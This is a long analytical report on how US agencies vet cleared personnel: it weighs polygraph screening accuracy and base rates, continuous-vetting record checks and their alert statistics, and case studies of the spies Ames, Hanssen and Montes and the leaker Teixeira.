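| Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail, A = 0.90 | Innocent people who fail, A = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 1,598 | About 3,600 |
| 5 of 10 | 340 | About 1,160 |
| 2 of 10 | 39 | About 210 |

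With the most lenient threshold and the optimistic accuracy of 0.90, investigators would look into only 41 people, but eight of the ten spies would pass.

Almost everyone who fails is innocent, so the share of staff who fail gives a good idea of how lenient an agency is. According to the National Research Council, a test with an accuracy of 0.80 catches about 25% of spies if 3% of staff fail, and about 13% if 1% fail. Even with an accuracy of 0.90, it catches only 48% and 30%, respectively.

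Passing a lenient test is therefore weak evidence of innocence. If 3% of people fail and the test's accuracy is 0.80, a pass lowers the chance that someone is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,300. Yet the committee found that many polygraph and counterintelligence officials believed a pass "cleared" a person of suspicion. At some agencies, new recruits who passed the polygraph got the same access as other staff before their background investigations were finished.

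Strict thresholds have also done damage at the CIA, which at one point had several hundred officers with unresolved polygraph results. The Webster Commission, which reviewed the FBI's security after the arrest of the spy Robert Hanssen, reported that these officers were in effect suspended, some for years, and that morale suffered badly.

Agencies may not know how strict their own examiners are. In a 1981 experiment by Szucko and Kleinmuntz, six experienced examiners scored the same 30 charts, half of them from guilty people, on an eight-point scale. If the same score had counted as failing for all six, the most lenient examiner would have failed 27% of the innocent people and the strictest 76%. Examiners also told the committee that they could influence how strongly people react, so an examiner could make a test stricter without changing the scoring rules.

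### What real programmes report

The Department of Defense's *Annual Polygraph Report to Congress* for fiscal year 1999 and the 2001 edition disclose results unusually openly. They cover military personnel, civilian staff and contractors who took the counterintelligence-scope test, which excludes drugs and ordinary crime. They do not include tests by the National Security Agency or the National Reconnaissance Office.

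| | 1999 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 8,289 | 8,784 |
| Reacted strongly, had an unclear result or gave significant information | 201 (2.4%) | 290 (3.3%) |
| Of these, cleared | 187 | 271 |
| Still under review | 13 | 19 |
| Denied access | 1 | 0 |

The 1999 count may be incomplete. The same report describes two people who were refused a clearance or access and a third whom the Air Force was discharging, though some of these cases may have begun before 1999.

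In the government's trial of the Test of Espionage and Sabotage, 22% of truthful people failed. At that rate, about 1,900 of the 8,784 people in the 2001 programme would have failed, but at most 290 did. The difference is probably largely because examiners ask for an explanation after a suspicious chart and then test again. In 2001, 262 people made an admission and then satisfied the examiner. This procedure protects honest staff, but a spy could also use a small confession to explain away a strong reaction.

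Only one person in 1999 failed outright without admitting anything. So the programme worked mostly as an interview that drew out admissions, and very few cases depended on the charts alone.

The reports do not mention any spy exposed by these tests. But if 1 in 14,000 people is a spy, a group of 8,784 would probably contain none, so one year's results can't show whether the test would catch a spy.

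The FBI judged a much larger share of its applicants deceptive, more than 5,800 (21%) of the roughly 27,000 it tested by polygraph between 1994 and 2001, according to the National Research Council. About 2,300 of these made admissions that disqualified them, and another 1,700 revealed something they had left out of their applications. The remaining 1,800 or so, about 7% of everyone tested, made no direct admission. Examiners judged them deceptive from their charts or because they seemed to be trying to beat the test.

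After Hanssen's arrest, the FBI tested about 700 of its own staff, and its director said that fewer than 1% had results that remained unresolved. This is lower than the figure for applicants partly because applicants also had to answer questions about drugs and crime. The staff figure also leaves out people whose strong reactions the FBI had already explained.

The FBI also treats applicants and employees differently, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Use of Polygraph Examinations in the Department of Justice* (2006). The FBI normally rejects an applicant who fails. An employee who fails without admitting anything may face a retest, a risk assessment and an investigation, and the FBI reassigns agents in sensitive jobs in the meantime. If investigators find nothing, the employee may return to normal work. Officials said the FBI had never dismissed anyone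 solely because of a routine security polygraph.

An employer has good reasons to be more lenient with staff than with applicants. It has trained its staff and given them knowledge that is hard to replace, while it can often find another applicant. The National Research Council pointed out that this depends on the job, since wrongly rejecting a nuclear physicist is a much greater loss than wrongly rejecting a baggage screener.

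The tests themselves are fairly cheap. The FBI estimated that its polygraph programme cost $8.9 million in fiscal year 2004, when it gave 11,567 tests of all kinds, or about $770 each. That figure includes training new examiners but apparently not the salaries of agents who gave tests alongside their other work. Investigating people who fail is an additional cost, which could be far larger if the threshold is strict.

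### What admissions are worth

Agencies usually defend polygraph screening by citing what people admit. A Pentagon study counted 3,903 admissions of misconduct from 43,434 tests in 2010–11, ranging from minor security lapses to serious crimes, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The study concluded that most of the information would not have come to light without the polygraph. Some of the tests were part of criminal investigations, so the 9% admission rate isn't for screening alone.

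The National Security Agency claimed in a 1993 letter to the White House that over 95% of its information on people who failed to meet clearance guidelines came from the polygraph process, according to ClearanceJobs' *How to Prepare for a Security Clearance Polygraph Examination* (2011).

That percentage depends partly on the order of the checks. The FBI, for example, tests applicants for special agent before it investigates their backgrounds. If an applicant admits during the polygraph to having sold drugs, the admission is credited to the polygraph, even if a former employer would have told an investigator the same thing a month later. To measure what the polygraph adds, an agency would have to complete the other checks first and record the results.

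The Defense Department's examples come closer to meeting that standard, because investigators had already interviewed and checked everyone in them. Most of the examples from 2001 concern carelessness. A courier routinely left classified papers in her car boot while she ate lunch, and a trainee kept copies of a Secret document in his barracks to study from. The examples from 1999 are more worrying. One man had given money to a friend from a country he was working on, slanted his reports in that country's favour and wanted to defect to Cuba.

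An employer would want to know about the second kind of admission, and perhaps the first, but neither shows that the machine detects lies. Psychologists have studied such admissions with the "bogus pipeline", a fake lie detector that participants believe is real. In a 1978 experiment by Quigley-Fernandez and Tedeschi, a researcher secretly gave students information about a test before they took it. Thirteen of the 20 students connected to the fake machine admitted this, compared with 1 of the 20 who were not. The groups were small, but the gap is too large to blame on chance.

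The best test of the polygraph would compare it with a fake one that both the examiner and the examinee believed was real. The National Research Council proposed such a comparison and found that nobody had done it. It also found that agencies did not record whether an admission came before the test or after the examiner asked about a suspicious chart. Only an admission about the question that produced the suspicious reaction is evidence that the test worked.

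Some admissions may also be false. In a 1991 study, Meyer and Youngjohn showed participants a fake chart with a strong reaction to a question about a minor theft they had not committed. Seventeen per cent then confessed to the theft. An agency should therefore confirm an admission independently before acting on it.

The agencies' best argument is that a suspicious result can start an investigation that finds real evidence. Gordon Barland, a polygraph researcher, makes this case in the online discussion *What's more effective than the polygraph?*, quoting an FBI affidavit about the CIA officer Harold Nicholson. Barland concludes that Nicholson's polygraph results were the first sign of his spying. Investigators then compared his travel with his bank records and found unexplained deposits after foreign trips. The case shows how an agency can use a test that it can't rely on alone, but not how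 many innocent people agencies investigated for each spy they found.

### Whether the tests deter people

The second argument for screening is deterrence. The National Research Council found no direct research on it in any setting, so it looked at comparable checks. Speed traps work by making people expect to be caught. Drug use fell in the American armed forces after they introduced frequent random testing. By the same reasoning, unpredictable polygraph tests should deter people more than tests at fixed intervals.

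The committee also heard that John Walker's Soviet handlers told him to avoid promotion to any job that required a polygraph, and to retire if he could not avoid it. If the story is true, the polygraph kept a spy out of some jobs, but he spied for years from jobs that didn't require one. An employer that tests only some of its staff may need to consider what an insider could steal from the untested jobs.

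The actual risk of getting caught seems to have been small. In fiscal year 2005 the FBI's random and periodic testing programme covered 18,384 people, and the FBI gave 2,481 security tests, enough to test about one person in seven. If each test caught 13% of spies, the model's estimate for a failure rate of 1% and an accuracy of 0.80, a spy in the programme had roughly a 2% chance of failing a test that year, which might not deter a spy who knew the odds.

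Publishing the results can also weaken the deterrent effect. The committee noted that a lenient test would deter people much less if everyone knew that nobody failed. Yet the Defense Department told Congress that nobody it tested in 2001 had lost access because of the test.

The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees, though its value for deterrence and for drawing out admissions might still justify some use. The Webster Commission wanted the FBI to test more people, but only those who could do the most damage, and to take no action on polygraph results alone. Testing fewer people reduces the number of false alarms and the cost of investigating them, but it doesn't reduce the chance that an innocent person who takes the test will fail.

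### Hunting leakers in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI both polygraphed staff to find out who had talked to reporters. There seems to be no public count of how many people they tested or how many leakers they identified this way.

In its 2026 search for leakers, the Pentagon gave polygraph tests to about 50 members of the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officer, according to Loving (2026), *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*. The tests took place in August, after news reports that the war with Iran had depleted American weapons stocks, according to Raw Story's *Pentagon straps its own staff to lie detectors* (2026). Those tested included some of the highest-ranking officials in the military, according to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*.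 By comparison, the FBI gave only 128 polygraph tests in all its staff misconduct investigations over the four fiscal years to 2005.

Conditions for polygraph testing are better in a leak investigation than in routine screening, because investigators know that a leak happened and can ask about it directly. They can also narrow the group they test. The Joint Staff has about 1,500 to 2,000 members, according to Deccan Chronicle's *50 US Military Officials Face Lie Detector Tests Over Leaks* (2026).

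Suppose one of them was the leaker, and the test had an accuracy of 0.80 and caught half of all liars. The results would depend on how many people investigators tested:

| People tested, including the leaker | Innocent people who would fail | Chance that a person who fails is the leaker |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 0.5 | About 50% |
| 50 | About 6 | About 8% |
| 1,750 | About 205 | About 0.2% |

In each case the leaker would have an even chance of passing. Narrowing 1,750 people to five, for example by checking who opened a document, would therefore do more to identify the leaker than the polygraph would. There may also have been several leakers, which would improve the odds, or none among the 50.

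Investigators probably couldn't use the concealed information test, because newspapers had already published the leaked information and investigators may not have known how it reached reporters.

There seems to be no public record of how many of the 50 failed or whether the tests identified a leaker. O'Neill (2026), in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, draws on 27 years at the CIA to warn that polygraph tests can convey more certainty than they deserve, and calls them more theatre than fact. Schneid (2026), in *What the Pentagon’s Sweeping Polygraph Hunt Has Revealed*, writes that the campaign showed how far the department would go to stop disclosures. Staff who noticed may leak less, but they may also be less willing to talk to reporters about things that aren't secret.

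## What continuous vetting has caught

Background investigations and most polygraph tests examine people at a single point, yet about 98% of the known spies who held a clearance seem to have turned to spying after they got it. Continuous vetting, which officials used to call continuous evaluation, runs automated record checks on people in the years after they are cleared.

### How a record becomes an alert

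The Pentagon's first version was the Automated Continuing Evaluation System (ACES), which its research centre PERSEREC developed over about twenty years. When the Department of Homeland Security tried it, ACES searched about 38 databases. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Automated Continuing Evaluation System (ACES) Pilot* (2007) describes what they held, including:

- credit reports from the three main bureaus
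- ownership of property, cars, boats and aircraft
- foreign trips on commercial and private flights
- arrests, warrants and protection orders
- police lists of people linked to violent gangs or terrorist groups
- military discharges and drug test results

The software then applied "if-then" rules. One rule flagged anyone who had lost a clearance at another agency for cause and left this off the questionnaire (Herbig, Zimmerman and Chandler, 2013, *The Evolution of the Automated Continuous Evaluation System (ACES) for Personnel Security*). Financial rules used thresholds, such as the size of a debt, and small changes to them had large effects. In a 2002 trial, ACES flagged 9.3% of 9,700 Air Force personnel with access to highly classified material. Adjudicators complained that many of the issues were trivial, so PERSEREC changed the financial thresholds, which cut the share flagged to about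 5%.

An alert is only a lead that an analyst has to check. GAO reported in 2017 that the Defense Department's later system, Mirador, checks some sources daily and others monthly, quarterly or yearly. The analyst counts an alert as valid if the record belongs to the right person, officials didn't already know about it, and it matters under the adjudicative guidelines. After a supervisor's review, the analyst sends a report to the person's security manager. If the matter needs investigating, an adjudicator reads the results and decides whether the person keeps the clearance.

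### What the trials found

The published trials produced very different rates.

| Trial | People checked | Flagged | Lost access or faced other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 2002 | 9,700 | 9.3% | No figure |
| Defense Department, 2004–05 | 12,710 | 3% | About 0.7% |
| Homeland Security, 2007–08 | 6,395 | 4.3% | No figure |
| Army, from 2012 | 3,370 | 21.7% | 3% |
| Defense Department, 2014–17 | 500,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |

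In the 2004 trial, PERSEREC checked people who were halfway to their next five-year reinvestigation. Adjudicators found something new in about 81% of the flagged cases and took action in 23%. One person had tax liens of more than $185,000, another had tested positive for amphetamines, and a third had several felony arrests.

The Army trial began with a random sample of 4,000 cleared personnel. Herbig and colleagues report that about 22% had flags, including 24 people with unpaid debts above $25,000. By May 2013 the Army had revoked 35 clearances and put conditions on 18 more. A 2014 report to the President gave seemingly final figures, probably for the same trial. According to ClearanceJobs' *OPM Releases Security Clearance Reform Report* (2014), 21.7% of 3,370 people had unreported derogatory information, and 3% had issues serious enough for the Army to suspend or revoke their clearances.

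The claim that one in five had something to hide is therefore roughly right, if minor matters count. Only about one in seven of those people lost access. The 3% comes to about 100 people, almost twice the 2013 count, perhaps because it includes suspensions and later decisions.

The Defense Department's own programme was far larger, growing from about 100,000 people in October 2014 to 500,000 in December 2016. By February 2017 it had produced 12,400 alerts, but analysts judged only 2,064 of them valid. The other five-sixths concerned the wrong person, something officials already knew, or something irrelevant.

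Those valid alerts concerned 1,816 people, and officials had finished with 1,307 cases:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Kept the clearance, with a note on file | 859 |
| Left, or no longer needed access | 375 |
| Revocation, condition or warning | 62 |

The table leaves 11 cases unexplained. In September 2017 the head of the Defense Security Service said that 48 of the 500,000, or about 1 in 10,000, had lost their clearances because of the checks, according to ClearanceJobs.

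### Why the rates differ so much

The share of people who lost access was about 300 times as high in the Army trial as in the department's figures. Comparing the Army's 21.7% with the department's 48 revocations in 500,000 gives a ratio of more than 2,000, but that overstates the difference because the Army figure is the share of people with a flag, not the share who lost a clearance.

Part of the difference comes from the sources each system searched. By 2013 ACES drew on more than 40 databases, and the Army trial added social media and a commercial supplier of public records. Mirador had only seven data sources in February 2017.

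The two programmes also counted outcomes differently. The Army's 3% includes suspensions, which can be temporary, while the department's 48 includes only revocations. Many of the department's cases were also unfinished, and more than half of the 500,000 had joined since December 2015. In the department's programme, 375 people left or gave up their access, six times the 62 who received a revocation, condition or warning. Nobody has published how many of the 375 left because of the alert. Counting all of them would bring the department's rate to about 0.09%, and the Army's would then be about 35 times as high.

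Flag rates also depended on who was screened. In the Homeland Security trial, the same software flagged 10.7% of people undergoing an initial investigation or a reinvestigation, but only 4.3% of people between investigations. The Army sample may have included more young soldiers with debts than Homeland Security's mix of military staff, civilians and contractors, although the published results don't include ages.

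Agencies also react differently to the same kind of record. In 2016 the State Department expanded its own trial to everyone investigated at the Top Secret level. By March 2017 it had not revoked any clearances as a result. It filed minor matters, such as traffic violations, for the next reinvestigation.

The department-wide figure is probably the better guide to what a large programme does routinely. The Army's figure gives some idea of what an employer might find by searching more records and acting more strictly. The favourable results call for some caution because PERSEREC ran most of the early trials of its own system.

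### How much sooner problems surface

The Defense Department estimated that, for people with Secret clearances, its checks found problems an average of 6 years and 7 months earlier than a ten-year reinvestigation would have. For people with Top Secret clearances, who were supposed to have a reinvestigation every five years, the checks found problems an average of 1 year and 5 months earlier.

If problems arose evenly over time and automated checks found each one immediately, the average gain would be half the time between reinvestigations, or five years for Secret and two and a half for Top Secret. The Secret estimate is higher, perhaps because many of those people had been investigated shortly before they enrolled. The estimates also assume that reinvestigations happened on schedule, but about 183,000 were waiting in June 2017, so the real gain was probably larger, except where people would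 have reported the problem themselves.

An employer that finds a problem early can help the employee as well as punish them. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting* describes officials working with a cleared person to resolve an issue before it grows. Help with debt could matter, since a third of known spies had debt problems, but no trial has measured whether such help prevents betrayal.

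### The programme in 2026

By October 2021 the Defense Department had enrolled all of its roughly 3.6 million cleared people in continuous vetting, according to the Department of War. The trade site ExecutiveGov reports that about 948,000 staff of private contractors made up roughly a quarter of everyone enrolled in 2026, which implies a total of about 3.8 million. The main gap is among staff in public-trust jobs, 54% of whom were enrolled in the quarter to June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council.

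Alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal year 2025, according to GAO. The Council's newer charts have no number labels, so *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* (Jones, 2026) estimates the figures by measuring the bars. It estimates that new alerts peaked at about 125,000 in the fourth quarter of fiscal year 2025 and then fell to about 50,000. The Council has not explained the fall. Jones also cites an official rate of 1.13 new alerts per 100 enrolled people in a quarter.

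An alert of this kind means only that someone needs to review new information, but the reviews take work. The number of follow-up investigations waiting for staff rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The agency that handles these investigations also investigates new applicants, so a surge in alerts can slow hiring. Unresolved alerts have also stopped some contractors' staff from moving to new jobs.

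The most recent public total of revocations seems to date from 2017. The government may not have better numbers internally. GAO reviewed seven agencies' data from 2024 and found that 86% of the statistics on continuous vetting were inaccurate or incomplete. In 2017, GAO asked the intelligence director's office to develop measures of how well the checks work, but officials there decided to wait until the programme was fully in place, according to HSToday. The Council itself rated progress on managing risk as "Poor" in its 2026 report because of delays in improving the checks.

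### Whether the checks have caught a spy

Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* describes two catches that officials have publicised. In one, an alert revealed an arrest warrant for attempted murder the day after the incident, five and a half years before the person's next reinvestigation was due. In the other, an alert in January 2021 identified someone whom a different agency was already investigating over possible terrorism. In both cases, police or investigators knew about the person first, and the employer found out from the alert.

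These trials and official accounts describe no case in which continuous vetting caught a spy or a leaker. The 2017 figures are weak evidence on this point, because so few of the 500,000 people would have been spies. The lack of reported cases since then is more informative. At the rough rate of one new offender a year for every 300,000 cleared people, which assumes that agencies catch only one in ten, about a dozen of the people enrolled since late 2021 would have become offenders each year, or some sixty by now. An agency might keep a successful case secret, but it would have good reason to publicize one. The airman Jack Teixeira shared classified documents online after the department had announced that everyone with a clearance was enrolled.

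Even if each of those dozen people set off one alert a year, they would be hard to spot. With about 50,000 new alerts a quarter, only about one in 17,000 would concern a spy, and that alert might be for something as common as an overdue loan.

### What no record shows

Record checks work best when betrayal leaves a trace with a bank, a court or a border officer. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer whose Soviet handlers paid him in cash, appeared in three of the reports that American law requires for cash transactions above $10,000. The Pentagon arranged access to such reports in 1995, the year after his arrest. A spy can avoid them by keeping the cash at home.

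A new loyalty doesn't show up in credit or arrest records, and neither does resentment of a manager, though both are common motives among known spies. Travel records may show a trip to Vienna but not whom the traveller met there. A leaker who acts out of conviction may have perfect credit and no arrests.

Automated checks can miss issues that come up only in an interview. In the Homeland Security trial, ACES found nothing in 30 cases where ordinary investigations had found an issue, and in 16 of those cases the issue came up only in the interview. None of the 30 people lost or failed to get a clearance, which suggests that the missed issues were minor. In a 2012 trial with 2,494 contractors, a package that combined automated checks with a questionnaire, an interview and local police checks did about as well as a full investigation. Each found cases that the other missed, 35 for the package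 and 23 for the investigation. The package went beyond database checks, so the trial doesn't show that databases alone can replace an investigator.

The case of the Navy spy John Walker illustrates what an interview could add to database searches. Herbig and colleagues use it to argue against predictable reinvestigations, because Walker left the Navy when one was approaching. But he was afraid that investigators would talk to his former wife, who knew he was spying. Database searches would not have involved her, and now that most routine reinvestigations have ended, an investigator may never speak to such a person. Walker also kept spying after he left, using friends and relatives who still had access.

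### Adding social media

Social media can show opinions and friendships that official records don't contain. The Army's 2012 trial also searched social media, but its published results don't separate what those searches found from what ACES found.

PERSEREC (2020) summarised a series of later trials on military applicants and cleared staff, in which public posts and web pages were sometimes the only source of a relevant fact. But the software of the time misread sarcasm, idiom and exaggeration, so people had to check its results, which made the searches expensive. Today's language models handle all three much better, so this objection has probably weakened. Interpreting posts more accurately still doesn't confirm that an account belongs to the right person.

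The rules for what counts as suspicious matter as much as the reading. ClearanceJobs describes someone flagged because a website listed them as an organiser and attendee of an American conference where foreigners may have been present. A rule like that would flag a large share of working scientists. Public accounts of these trials give no error rates, so an employer can't tell how many such flags to expect for each useful one.

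### Monitoring computer activity

Continuous vetting mostly searches records of life outside work. Computer monitoring covers what staff do with the employer's own files, such as opening documents unrelated to their jobs or copying thousands of files at night. An agency can feed results from monitoring its own systems into continuous vetting, but the explainer *Continuous Vetting vs. Continuous Evaluation* classes this as an extra, agency-specific check. Enrolment in the government's record checks therefore doesn't mean that anyone is watching a person's downloads.

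In 2015 IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research agency, sought proposals to help monitoring distinguish spies from ordinary users by planting signals on a network that only spies would react to, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2015). For example, staff might see a hint that certain file searches could attract attention. Someone running those searches for their job would probably ignore it, while a spy might abruptly stop searching. The announcement reported no results.

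There seem to be no published error rates for monitoring in a cleared workforce, but spies are so rare that even a low error rate would produce many false alarms for each one. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1 person in 1,000 each working day. In an organisation of 5,000 people, that makes five false alarms a day, or about 1,250 a year. At the rate estimated for people with Top Secret clearances, an organisation of that size would have about one spy every 28 years, so the monitor would raise about 35,000 false alarms for each spy.

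However, those false alarms are much easier to resolve than a failed polygraph test. An analyst can see which files the person copied and ask a manager whether the work required them, often within minutes. An alert about downloads can also arrive during the theft, when the employer may still be able to stop it.

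## What vetting found and missed in known cases

Very few of the people in the polygraph programmes and record-check trials are likely to have been spies, so the results are weak evidence of how well the checks detect them. Official inquiries into individual spies and leakers fill part of this gap, because investigators reviewed the files and worked out what each employer had known. The questions in each case are what checks the employer made, what they found, who could have acted on the findings, and what finally exposed the person.

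### Aldrich Ames, who passed two polygraphs while spying

Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from April 1985 until the FBI arrested him in February 1994. His information led to the execution of at least ten CIA and FBI sources, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General. The fullest public account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), which draws heavily on a parallel inquiry by the CIA Inspector General.

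When the CIA vetted Aldrich Ames for hiring, there was almost nothing to find. He was 20 when he took a polygraph test in March 1962, and he admitted that he and a friend had drunkenly taken a delivery bicycle. He passed, and his police and credit records were clean. He began spying 23 years later.

Aldrich Ames gave the CIA several reasons to worry before he began spying. He left a briefcase of classified papers on a New York subway train in 1976. In Mexico City he was once so drunk after a car accident that he couldn't answer the police. He also failed to report his relationship with a Colombian diplomat, Rosario Casas, as required. When he said in 1984 that he would marry her, the counterintelligence staff recommended moving him to a less sensitive job, which would have required no proof that he was disloyal. The head of operations agreed, but a congressional committee later found no record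 that anyone did anything further. Ames stayed in charge of counterintelligence for Soviet operations, and within about a year he was selling the names of Soviet sources.

In May 1986, a year after his first payment, Ames reacted strongly on a routine polygraph when asked whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him. After he explained that his work made him sensitive to the subject, the examiner retested and passed him. When FBI examiners reread the charts in 1993, they also saw signs of deception on the question about disclosing classified material.

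The CIA's best chance to catch him came from a colleague who knew that Rosario's family was not rich.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 1989 | The colleague reports that Ames is living beyond his means |
| January 1990 | The Treasury identifies three large cash transactions. The investigator leaves for a two-month course and nobody takes over |
| December 1990 | After months on other leads, the investigator asks for a reinvestigation and a polygraph |
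| April 1991 | Co-workers describe Ames's spending and say they distrust him. A security officer sees no counterintelligence implications. Ames passes the polygraph |
| July 1991 | A CIA officer in Bogotá reports, on thin evidence, that Rosario's family is well off |
| Autumn 1991 | The CIA puts the inquiry on hold |
| June to August 1992 | Banks and card companies report bills of up to $30,000 a month and deposits of hundreds of thousands of dollars |
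| February 1994 | The FBI arrests Ames |

The reinvestigation finished on the day of the first polygraph session in April 1991, so the examiner did not have the co-workers' remarks before the test. Ames again reacted to a relevant question, this time about hiding contacts with foreigners. A different examiner tested him four days later and passed him. The first examiner noted being "not 100% convinced because of the money situation", but nobody asked Ames about specific purchases. He had bought his house for $540,000 in cash and had a notarised letter ready that described the money as a gift from his mother-in-law. Passing the second test made the investigators less suspicious of him.

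Several current and former examiners told the CIA's inspector general that both tests were invalid because Ames's examiners had been too friendly for him to fear being caught. That may be right, but the explanation is also convenient for people who believe in the polygraph. The charts did point to the right subject both times, but the examiners accepted an innocent explanation or a calmer second test, as they do for the many loyal staff who react strongly.

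The investigators also had an understandable reason to believe Ames's story about a rich wife. In 1988 one of them had spent about a year investigating another officer, who had trouble with polygraphs and spent far more than a CIA salary allowed. The money turned out to be a spouse's inheritance. The CIA removed this apparently innocent officer from sensitive work, while Ames, who passed his polygraphs, kept his access.

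More than a dozen officials had ignored warnings or complaints about Ames, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Officials Are Criticized in Report on Ames Spy Case* (1994). Bank records and an informant exposed him. The records made him the leading suspect for some investigators, but in March 1993 the joint CIA and FBI team's final report still listed him as one of 40 people with access to the lost cases. Two months later a former Communist intelligence officer gave the FBI information that let it focus on him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Informant Credited With Unmasking CIA Spy* (1994).

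### Robert Hanssen, whom the FBI hardly checked

Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow in three periods between 1979 and 2001. His case is poor evidence on whether vetting works, because the FBI vetted him so little. In his 25 years there, it never gave him a polygraph or asked him to disclose his finances, and it reinvestigated him only once, in 1996, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003).

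On paper, Hanssen was a good applicant to the FBI in 1976, a former police officer with a business degree and an accountancy qualification. The inspector general's team thought that flaws he had before he joined, including low self-esteem and a fascination with espionage, probably contributed more to his spying than anything that happened to him at work. These flaws did not come up when he applied, and a background investigator would have had little chance of spotting them. He volunteered to spy for Soviet military intelligence in 1979.

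Robert Hanssen's 1996 reinvestigation raised warning signs that nobody resolved. The FBI kept its investigators from interviewing him or seeing his personnel file, security file or credit reports, so they relied mainly on references he had chosen. In Carney's study of the same year, the interview and the credit report were two of the most productive sources, and references chosen by the subject were one of the weaker ones.

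People around Hanssen knew more than the investigators did. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about $5,000 in unexplained cash that Hanssen's wife had found, and about other things that worried him. The supervisor dismissed the report, and the FBI had no procedure that required him to pass it on. Colleagues saw Hanssen reveal secrets to people who had no need to know them, and a security manager accepted his excuse for putting password-cracking software on an FBI computer. Nobody recorded any of these breaches in his personnel or security file.

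The Webster Commission, formally the Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs, also examined Hanssen's finances. According to Time (2002), individual investigators had noticed that he spent more than he earned, and he paid for some home improvements in cash, but nobody followed up. Fox News reported that Hanssen told the commission that only a complete check of his finances and bank deposits could have uncovered him. A spy's opinion on this is weak evidence, but the facts support Hanssen's, because he had put thousands of dollars in Soviet cash into a savings account in his own name, a block from FBI headquarters.

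It is less clear that a polygraph would have caught Hanssen. After Ames's arrest, managers in the FBI's national security division asked for random polygraph tests, but the bureau's leaders refused, largely because they feared false positives. At a realistic accuracy for screening, a test strict enough to give Hanssen an even chance of failing would also have failed more than a tenth of his loyal colleagues. To find him, the FBI would then have had to thoroughly investigate everyone who failed.

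While looking for the spy who turned out to be Hanssen, the FBI spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer, partly because some of the officer's behaviour seemed suspicious, and sent the Justice Department a 70-page report on the officer. Hanssen meanwhile searched the FBI's computer system for his own name and address to see whether he was a suspect. The system could log such searches, but the FBI did not review the logs unless someone had made an allegation. In late 2000 the FBI received information that identified Hanssen as the spy, and arrested him in February 2001.

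### Ana Montes, who was already working for Cuba when she was hired

Montes is the rare case in which a perfect check at hiring would have found a spy. She got her first clearance at the Justice Department after a favourable investigation in 1980. In 1984 a fellow graduate student who was working for Cuba introduced her to a Cuban intelligence officer, and in March 1985 she travelled secretly to Cuba. She joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) as an analyst that September and spied from there until 2001.

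Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba while working at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), knew that DIA did not polygraph applicants, according to the Defense Department Office of the Inspector General's report on her case, *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate...* (2005). DIA interviewed her before she started and gave her an interim clearance while the full investigation continued. She had no expensive habits or political activity to attract attention, and she took no payment for her spying.

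Montes's background investigation finished nine months after she started the job and raised concerns about false statements and her trustworthiness. Because she was still on probation, security staff suggested that the personnel office consider dismissing her. Officials could not agree whether this was a security or a personnel matter, and nobody took formal action. Montes had also openly opposed American policy in Latin America. When an investigator asked about her loyalty, she said that citizens are entitled to disagree with their government, a fair answer that many loyal officials could have given.

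In 1991 Ana Montes, a DIA analyst who was spying for Cuba, admitted that when she applied she had lied about the date of past conduct because she feared losing the job. DIA's reviewers still worried about her honesty, but the lie was six years old and they renewed her access. A few years later she passed a polygraph. The inspector general afterwards recommended better training against countermeasures (tricks for beating the test), which suggests she used some.

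In 1996, a colleague reported Ana Montes, a DIA analyst who was spying for Cuba. He was suspicious of her behaviour around the time Cuba shot down two planes flown by an exile group, and of her ties to academics who worked on Cuba. A DIA investigator interviewed her and others, and their accounts supported hers. She also passed a routine reinvestigation that winter with no concerns noted.

From 1998 the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent, and at first thought the agent probably worked for the CIA. One clue was that the agent had travelled to the American base at Guantánamo Bay, but the military had already destroyed the relevant flight records. Scott Carmichael, the DIA investigator who had interviewed Montes in 1996, writes in *True Believer* (2007) that he recognised her when he heard the FBI's description in 2000. The colleague's report had failed as a warning, but because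 of it Carmichael already knew of Montes when he heard the description four years later.

A Defense Department counterintelligence official told the inspector general, "We only really catch the dumb spies," and said they had caught Montes only because of luck.

### Jack Teixeira, whose supervisors kept their warnings to themselves

Teixeira was an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who looked after computer systems at an intelligence unit. He posted classified documents on Discord, an online chat platform. He seems to have wanted to impress his friends and, unlike the others, was not working for a foreign state or selling anything.

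In 2018, before Jack Teixeira enlisted, his high school suspended him at age 16 after a classmate heard him talk about petrol bombs, guns at school and racial threats. Local police refused him a gun permit because of those remarks. Officials knew about the incident before he received a Top Secret clearance in 2021. Under the whole-person concept, they could reasonably decide that the remarks, which led to no criminal charge, did not make him unfit three years later. The remarks suggested a risk of violence more than a risk of leaking.

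His supervisors' observations were more relevant. In September 2022 they caught him taking notes on classified intelligence and told him to stop. The next month they ordered him to stop digging into intelligence that had nothing to do with his job, and a few months later a colleague saw him doing it again. They recorded all of this in writing, but he kept his access.

In December 2023, the Air Force's inspector general reported that three people in the unit had understood their duty to report him to security officials and had deliberately not done so, some because they feared that security staff would overreact. If any of the three had spoken up, the leaks would probably have ended several months earlier. Nobody had told commanders about the concerns raised during his clearance process either, so they had no reason to connect the school incident with the note-taking. The Air Force disciplined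 15 people.

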